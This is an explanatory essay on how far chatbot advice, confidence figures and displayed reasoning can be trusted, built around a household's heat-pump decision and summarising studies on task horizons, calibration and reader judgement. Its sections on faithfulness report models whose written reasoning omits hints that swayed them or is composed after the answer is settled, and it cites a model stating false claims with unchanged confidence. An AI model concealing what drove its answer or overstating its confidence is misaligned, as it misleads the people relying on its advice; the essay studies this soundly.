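Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. By the same formula, a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

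In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis that adds a second number, k, to describe how the hazard changes:

chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI models were around 0.6. At that value, a model has about a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But on a task a tenth as long as its horizon, its chance is about 84%, compared with 93% under a constant hazard.

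Zhao shows that the falling hazard can't establish that a model is less likely to fail at later steps once it has survived the early ones, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks were easy and half hard, nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easy half. Success would therefore fall off more slowly with length, even if the hazard within every task were constant or rising.

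Models have improved a lot since those first measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

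The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

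An energy adviser might need an afternoon to work out whether a heat pump suits a particular house. That is well within the 27-hour horizon, but that horizon is for 50% success, and a household wants advice that is right far more often. A 27-hour horizon would imply 99% success on tasks of about 23 minutes if the hazard is constant, but only on tasks of about a minute and a half if k is 0.6. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because formulas that fit the data about equally well produce very different estimates.

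### Checkable tasks and open questions

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, but the household has no known correct answer to check against. It may take several winters to learn what the heat pump costs to run, and even then no one will know exactly what the boiler would have cost over the same years.

This difference affects how developers train models. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method works best when a computer can score the attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use this method, and warned that it may not have sped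 up as much in other kinds of work.

Models also recover from errors more easily when the task can be checked. A model that writes a faulty program can run it, detect the failure and try again. But if it assumes the wrong seasonal performance, nothing in the rest of the calculation signals the error.

METR's update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use in its own research. The staff found none good enough to use, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close, whereas every model had clearly fallen short a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So few tasks give little idea of how quickly models will improve at judgement.

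Results from ordinary workplaces also support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated the 80% horizon on real work from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own use of AI. It was about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, far below what extrapolating from METR's chart would give.

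None of these tests measures how often a chatbot gives households good advice. But questions like the heat pump one resemble the harder kind of work, because they span several fields, their facts may be incomplete, and someone has to decide which considerations matter. A model's record on mathematics and programming problems is therefore a poor guide to how often its advice on such questions is right.

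### What displayed reasoning can and cannot reveal

When a chatbot shows its reasoning, a reader can examine the argument. With the heat pump table, the household can redo the divisions, compare the tariffs with its bills and ask where the 3.0 came from. But the table leaves out any consideration the chatbot never raised, and readers often fail to notice such omissions.

The reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. Researchers call it faithful when it does. One test is to add something that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average,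 and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

If the household's first message said that a neighbour regretted buying a heat pump, the remark could sway the recommendation in the same way without appearing in the table. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The hints also gave the models a shortcut, since copying a suggested answer does not require pages of reasoning.

When a problem is hard enough that the model needs the written steps, the text is probably a better guide to how it reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning theater* (2026) by training small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy recall questions, the programs could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it, which suggests that the model wrote much of the reasoning after settling on an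 answer. On difficult science questions, the predicted answer changed more as the model reasoned, so the written steps seemed to help the model reach its answer.

A long answer to the household could contain both kinds of reasoning. The model has to work out the payback period, but it might have been biased towards the boiler from the start and picked a seasonal performance figure to support it, and the table would look the same whether or not it had.

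### Which signs of care go with right answers

Reasoning models often write things like "wait, let me check that" or "alternatively". Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether such behaviour goes with right answers. They collected 15,282 traces, meaning a model's written reasoning together with its answer, from 15 freely downloadable models. The problems covered logic, mathematics, visual puzzles and specialist knowledge. Another model, GPT-4o, read each trace and marked which of nine behaviours it contained. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated what they call lift:

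lift = share of answers right when the behaviour is present − share right when it is absent

The table gives the lift in percentage points for four of the behaviours, and how often reasoning models and ordinary models displayed them across the different sets of problems:

| Behaviour | Lift, text problems | Lift, problems with images | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 | about as often as ordinary models | about as often as reasoning models |
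| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +20.1 | 21–55% | 3–15% |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +1.0 | 22–52% | 4–18% |
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | −16.1 | 25–85% | 4–28% |

Using the appropriate facts or framework for the field and recognising when information was missing were also strongly associated with right answers, though neither behaviour is in the table. The behaviours that had become much more common in reasoning models were correcting steps, considering alternatives and expressing doubt. These make an answer look careful, but they had the weakest association with right answers.

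The lift for well-matched confidence is probably overestimated. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it marked the traces, which may have made it more likely to rate confidence in a right answer as well matched. Non-specialists would also struggle to use this sign, because they would have to judge how strong the reasoning is. They can easily see when the chatbot expresses doubt or corrects itself.

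Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since a model is more likely both to express doubt about a hard problem and to get it wrong. To control for difficulty, the researchers had one small model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared the eight answers to each problem with one another. With reasoning switched on, doubt made almost no difference to accuracy. Answers in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than those in which it didn't.

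A self-correction shows that the model both made a mistake and identified it, so it matters most once something has gone wrong. Among traces with at least one reasoning error, those with a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer.

Reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of faulty traces on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On questions requiring specialist knowledge, the figures were 16.8% and 6.3%. A model may be able to correct a calculation using only the problem itself, but it may have no information that would reveal a factual error.

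Most of the models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger and newer models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to correct. In one family of models, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points in the smallest version to 5.9 in the largest. The researchers also tested seven leading models on 198 difficult science questions and found the same ranking of behaviours in the responses that users can see, so expressions of doubt or second thoughts are probably still a weak guide to whether an answer is right.

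## What a chatbot's stated confidence is worth

The household could ask the chatbot how sure it is that the heat pump would cost about 1,000 a year to run, instead of looking for signs of doubt in its reasoning. Suppose it replies "90%". That number would be useful if answers given at 90% were right about 90% of the time. It would also be useful if right answers usually got higher numbers than wrong ones, and either of these can be true without the other.

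### Measuring confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, states 90% confidence in each answer and gets six right. Its confidence is 30 points too high. To measure such gaps over many answers, researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or calibration error for short:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

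All ten answers fall into one band here, so the calibration error is 30 points. The Brier score works answer by answer instead. If p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

If a chatbot states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, its Brier score is 0.33. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so zero is a perfect score. Each of the six right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. If the chatbot had stated 60% for all ten answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but the user still wouldn't know which four were wrong.

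Discrimination is how well a chatbot's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

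| Confidence stated for the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the six right ones, 30% for the four wrong ones | 24 points | 0.06 | 1 |

The last row is the most useful to a reader, even though its calibration is poor. Every answer given at 80% was correct and every answer given at 30% was wrong, so a reader who acted only on the 80% answers would make no mistakes.

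The Brier score also has a property that matters for training. If an answer's real chance of being right is q, the score to expect from stating p is:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so stating the real chance gives the best possible score. In the first row of the table, q is 0.6 and the two parts are 0.09 and 0.24.

All these measures need many questions with known answers. They can show how well calibrated the chatbot is on questions like the household's, but not whether the household's single "90%" was well calibrated. There is hardly any record of how the chatbot does on advice like "keep the boiler", because such advice may never turn out clearly right or wrong.

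### Where the number comes from

A chatbot generates a confidence figure such as "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, one probable token at a time. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people talk when they are sure of something, without learning how often those people are right.

Later training can make a model's stated confidence less informative. If reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, a wrong guess isn't penalized, so the model has an incentive to guess when it is unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured how such training affects stated confidence in two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. After training on mathematics problems for correctness alone, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3%,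 but its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528. The smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so its confidence was almost no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence levels also cluster at the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from three small models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

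The chatbot gives its confidence number after its reasoning, so the reasoning influences the number. When it states its confidence in the heat pump's running cost, its input already includes a page of tidy working that assumes a seasonal performance of 3.0.

Developers who can see a model's token probabilities have another signal in the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. For models that answer without reasoning first, this signal is better than stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities in four such models, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on long answers and also found that token probabilities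 did better.

Reasoning makes token probability a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. As the written reasoning approached a conclusion, the words of that conclusion became increasingly probable, whether or not it was correct. In one example, the probability of the wrong answer "3 inches" rose as the reasoning approached it. The token probability had come to measure how well the answer fitted the reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that in one model, Qwen3-8B, higher token probability went with right answers when reasoning was switched off but with wrong answers when it was switched on.

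Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, but they can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Welch and colleagues found that this still worked when models reasoned, although Althoubi found that reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers agree more often.

### How recent models do

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the easier version, the models received only the documents needed for the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, and the grading program marked 82.9% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5 rated 97 answers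 at 90 or above, with an average of 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Its confidence was less reliable between 80 and 89, where only 65% of its 20 answers were right.

On the harder version, which added irrelevant documents, the six models together stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. The measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably too large, because the grading program rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the 72% share fell to about half.

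Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Some required careful calculation or picturing moving objects. Others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on most of them and scored 0.367.

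The right correction to a chatbot's stated confidence therefore depends on the model and the subject, and may even be upwards, so a household can't correct it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Newer models aren't always better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, either. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for the older and much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. The ranking is uncertain because the test had only 108 medical questions. GPT-5.5 made too few mistakes on them for a meaningful comparison. The fewer mistakes a model makes, the harder it is to find out whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

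On problems at the edge of a model's ability, the probabilities it states can be far off and still useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each before attempting it. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

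But the AUROC was 0.714. Of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, the model solved 4, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the forecasts to decide what to try first, though nine successes are too few to measure the benefit precisely. Part of the overconfidence may also come from how the list was made, because a model that searches a large field for problems it rates as solvable will pick many it has overrated. The model was also forecasting work it had not yet done, which differs from stating confidence in a finished answer.

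### Confidence as commitment to an answer

Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, asked what stated confidence measures if it tracks correctness so loosely. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The model had not heard about the second stage when it stated its confidence. Kumaran then compared how well the confidence predicted each outcome:

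gap = AUROC for predicting whether the model keeps its answer − AUROC for predicting whether the answer is right

Across eight models, four question sets and several wordings, the gap averaged 0.16 in favour of keeping the answer. The four reasoning models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B, had about as large a gap as the other four. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap.

Stated confidence could still be only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withdrew every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence would predict the withdrawals better than the mistakes anyway. For the models that didn't reason, Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model kept its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

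The test uses token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. They are less reliable for this in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. But Kumaran also found the same pattern inside a model. A small program that read Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered predicted whether the model would keep its answer (AUROC about 0.94) much better than whether the answer was right (about 0.66).

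So when the household hears "90%", it learns more about whether the chatbot would stick to its running-cost estimate than about whether the estimate is right. The two are related, because models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge texts, their verdicts fit their stated confidence better than older models' verdicts did. That makes the newer models more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

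### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many chatbots let the user choose a mode that reasons for longer. Studies differ on whether longer reasoning makes a chatbot's stated confidence more trustworthy, partly because they tested models on different kinds of tasks.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models problems with many solutions, such as finding every timetable that avoids clashes between courses. They asked the models how confident they were in their lists and compared that confidence with the share of all solutions found. Models that reasoned briefly found few solutions but were very confident, with calibration errors above 78 points on the timetables. Models trained to reason at length found more and were less confident. Their calibration error was below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini but above 56 points for the openly available models. Two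 of the three pairs compared different models, so reasoning length was not the only difference. However, longer reasoning also went with lower confidence among the models that reasoned at length.

In these problems, more searching can turn up a solution the model had missed, which is a good reason to doubt that the list is complete. More reasoning doesn't give the model a similar reason for doubt when it is missing a fact. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and giving them more room to reason made them more overconfident. A system that could search for evidence got 89.3% right. So longer reasoning might lead the household's chatbot to think of options it had overlooked, such as a smaller pump or new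 radiators, and to be less sure of its advice, but it wouldn't reveal that the electricity tariff had changed last month.

The choice of questions also affects the results. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. More reasoning increased the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because every answer to these questions was wrong, any rise in confidence made calibration worse. The analysis can't show whether confidence in right answers rose by more, which would have made confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

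Whether reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates depends on the measure. Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning training or an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning made the answers more accurate and reduced the calibration error, but it lowered the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by about 23%. These results rest mainly on token probabilities. Higher accuracy explained the whole improvement in calibration. This distinction will matter more as chatbots get better. If a chatbot always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, its calibration becomes perfect even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. Users would see fewer mistakes but get no more help in spotting them.

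In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. Here too, some of the improvement may come from more right answers, because the Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence.

The accuracy of a model's stated confidence probably depends more on what the model does while reasoning than on how long it reasons. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as their reasoning went on. When the researchers removed parts of the reasoning, exploring alternatives and going back on earlier steps turned out to contribute most to the improvement. Considering alternatives had almost no association with right answers in the reasoning traces that Nyandwi and colleagues analysed, but it may still give a model grounds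 for lowering its confidence.

Some evidence that longer reasoning makes chatbots overconfident is very weak. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes that claim based on 47 trick questions put to a small Llama model. But the calibration error it reports fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning. It also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

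### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewarding correctness alone encourages guessing, the obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence as well. The best-known method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence p, and sets y to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. If the model states a confidence of p and its real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. It can't gain by giving bad answers with low confidence, because q² grows as its answers get better.

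In practice, this training improves calibration more easily than discrimination. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the calibration error fell but the AUROC didn't improve. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken outputs that a model actually produces, and this model's stated confidence was almost never low. It learned to shift between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that, after such training, right and wrong answers were given the same few confidence values.

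To solve this, Wang and colleagues first teach the model to use the whole scale. For each training question, they collect 50 answers from the model and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 60%, so the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, the same pattern as in the last row of the table of ten answers. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, but train it to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers. With this preparation, five reinforcement learning methods gave better calibration and discrimination across 16 sets of test problems, including some outside mathematics.

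CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward depends on how closely this matches the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the reward depends on how closely that matches the result. A further reward for right answers keeps accuracy up. Training starts with the first estimate alone, because otherwise that estimate collapses to a few values and never recovers.

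The researchers trained the models only on mathematics problems and then also tested them on other subjects. The table compares the models before and after this training, using the confidence stated after the answer:

| Test questions | Calibration error in points, 7-billion model | AUROC, 7-billion model | Calibration error in points, 30-billion model | AUROC, 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
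| Mathematics, as in training | 20.8 → 2.8 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 13.7 → 2.2 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| Difficult science | 41.9 → 9.3 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 24.8 → 2.5 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| General knowledge | 27.6 → 8.2 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 29.8 → 11.1 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| Hard factual questions | 72.0 → 29.6 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 88.7 → 39.9 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every subject, but the improvement carried over least to hard factual questions, which both models answered correctly only about 5% of the time. The larger model's calibration was still off by about 40 points on those questions. In science, the smaller model became much better calibrated, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A user who asks about tariffs, grants and engineering can't assume that a model well calibrated in one field will be well calibrated in another.

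One rival method shows why calibration error can mislead on its own. It had the model state its confidence only before reasoning, and it cut the larger model's calibration error in mathematics to 2.3 points, almost as low as CALIBER's. But its AUROC was 0.508, because the model had in effect learned its average score and repeated it for every question.

None of these experiments tested a consumer chatbot. Companies publish little about the rewards they use in training, so someone using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't tell whether the chatbot's stated confidence comes from training of this kind.

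### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Kalai and co-authors (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then never lower a score, and developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and scoring as follows:

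- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t ÷ (1 − t) points

At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with exactly a 75% chance of being right would expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining, so answering raises its expected score only above the threshold. A household could accept a low threshold for a rough idea of running costs and want a high one before it signs a contract.

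In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea during the reasoning. They trained a model to insert a marker wherever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and none with one. Under these rewards, using the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

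Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. About two in five wrong answers still had no warning. The method did about equally well on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. All the tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether it would work for estimates or advice.

Declining to answer helps only to the extent that a chatbot can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In Kumaran's experiments, the reasoning models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every test, but only by 5 to 26 percentage points. With a gap that small, a chatbot would have to withhold many right answers to stop most of its wrong ones.

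### Confidence claim by claim

A single percentage for the whole heat pump answer covers both a division that is almost certainly right and a seasonal performance figure that may not suit the house. A separate confidence for each claim would be more useful, if the chatbot could tell which of its claims were weak. Sánchez describes a case in which Fable 5 apparently couldn't. While helping with the paper, it presented accurate tables of results alongside three false statements about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone or confidence. Sánchez noticed the errors only because the statements didn't fit together. One incident can't show how often this happens, but a single percentage for such a reply wouldn't help a reader decide which parts to check.

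Amit and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence picks out the wrong pieces of a long answer. They set tasks whose answers a computer could check piece by piece, such as multiplying large matrices, where every number in the result is either right or wrong. For each model, they compared the pieces within a single answer. Many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, so their confidence was often little better than guessing. It worked better for whole lines than for single items. The tests mostly used token probabilities to measure confidence, and stated confidence did worse.

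*CALIBER* and related methods don't solve this problem, because they train a model to state one confidence level for the whole answer. Guo and colleagues' marker comes closer to solving it, because it appears at the doubtful step.

Even if the chatbot's confidence in each claim were reliable, a range would be more useful to the household than a single figure. "90% sure that the seasonal performance is 3.0" is hard to interpret, because the real figure will almost never be exactly 3.0. If the chatbot said it was 90% sure that the performance would fall between 2.8 and 3.6, the household could put both ends into the calculation. At 2.8 the pump costs more to run than the boiler and never pays for itself, while at 3.6 it saves 200 a year and pays back its extra price in seven and a half years. The household would then see that the advice depends on this figure, even if the chatbot had stated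 high confidence in every line of the table.

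## How readers judge an answer that comes with reasoning

Whatever confidence the chatbot states, the household has to decide whether to believe the advice. The household knows little about heating, so it has to judge largely by the answer's length, its tone and whether the steps seem to make sense. Experiments that compare such impressions with the correct answers suggest that the impressions are a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

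### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge a model's confidence from its explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o trivia questions, and measured each model's confidence by its token probabilities. The models then explained their answers. The 301 participants were in the United States, and most had no training in the exam subjects. Each read explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

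The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the models' confidence in two ways:

- calibration gap = calibration error of the readers' estimates − calibration error of the model's confidence
- discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of the readers' estimates

Readers did worse than the models on both measures. The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained their answers in their usual way:

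| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers were only a little better than chance at judging the answers. They also tended to be too confident in the answers to the exam questions. Those who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

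The choice of questions probably explains part of the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions, whatever the explanations were like. This doesn't explain the low AUROCs, though, because a reader whose estimates are too high overall can still give right answers higher estimates than wrong ones.

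A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations, typically about 60 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The experiment did not test answers as long as the household could get from a chatbot, which might be ten times the length of the longest explanation.

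In the same experiment, each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. Both gaps were much smaller in this subset. No participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so the result simulates what such a chatbot might achieve.

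Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people find better ones. In the exam part of the study, participants answered the questions themselves after reading the explanation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their answers either. A household in this position would know that the seasonal performance figure was uncertain but not what the right figure was, although unlike the participants, it could ask an installer.

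The method also depends on a good measure of the model's confidence. Welch and colleagues found that token probabilities become less reliable when a model reasons at length before answering. None of the three models did this, so matching an answer's wording to token probabilities might help less with current chatbots.

### Which mistakes readers notice

A long answer gives readers more to examine than a bare statement of confidence. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in a model's reasoning to test what people notice. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture, a short description and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning for each. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was not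 in the picture or description.

Each of 800 participants saw one example and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
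| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed about six in ten omissions but only about a third of the contradictions and inventions. They could see a contradiction on the page, but to notice an omission they had to know what should have been there. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, which would make the omissions look more serious than they were. But Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common kind of error in the unedited reasoning of six models. A standing charge missing from the heat pump table would be an example of an omission.

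People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. People who noticed an error gave much lower ratings, with average trust of 1.99 compared with 3.12. The study can't establish whether noticing the error lowered their ratings, because someone who already disagrees with a verdict may look harder for mistakes.

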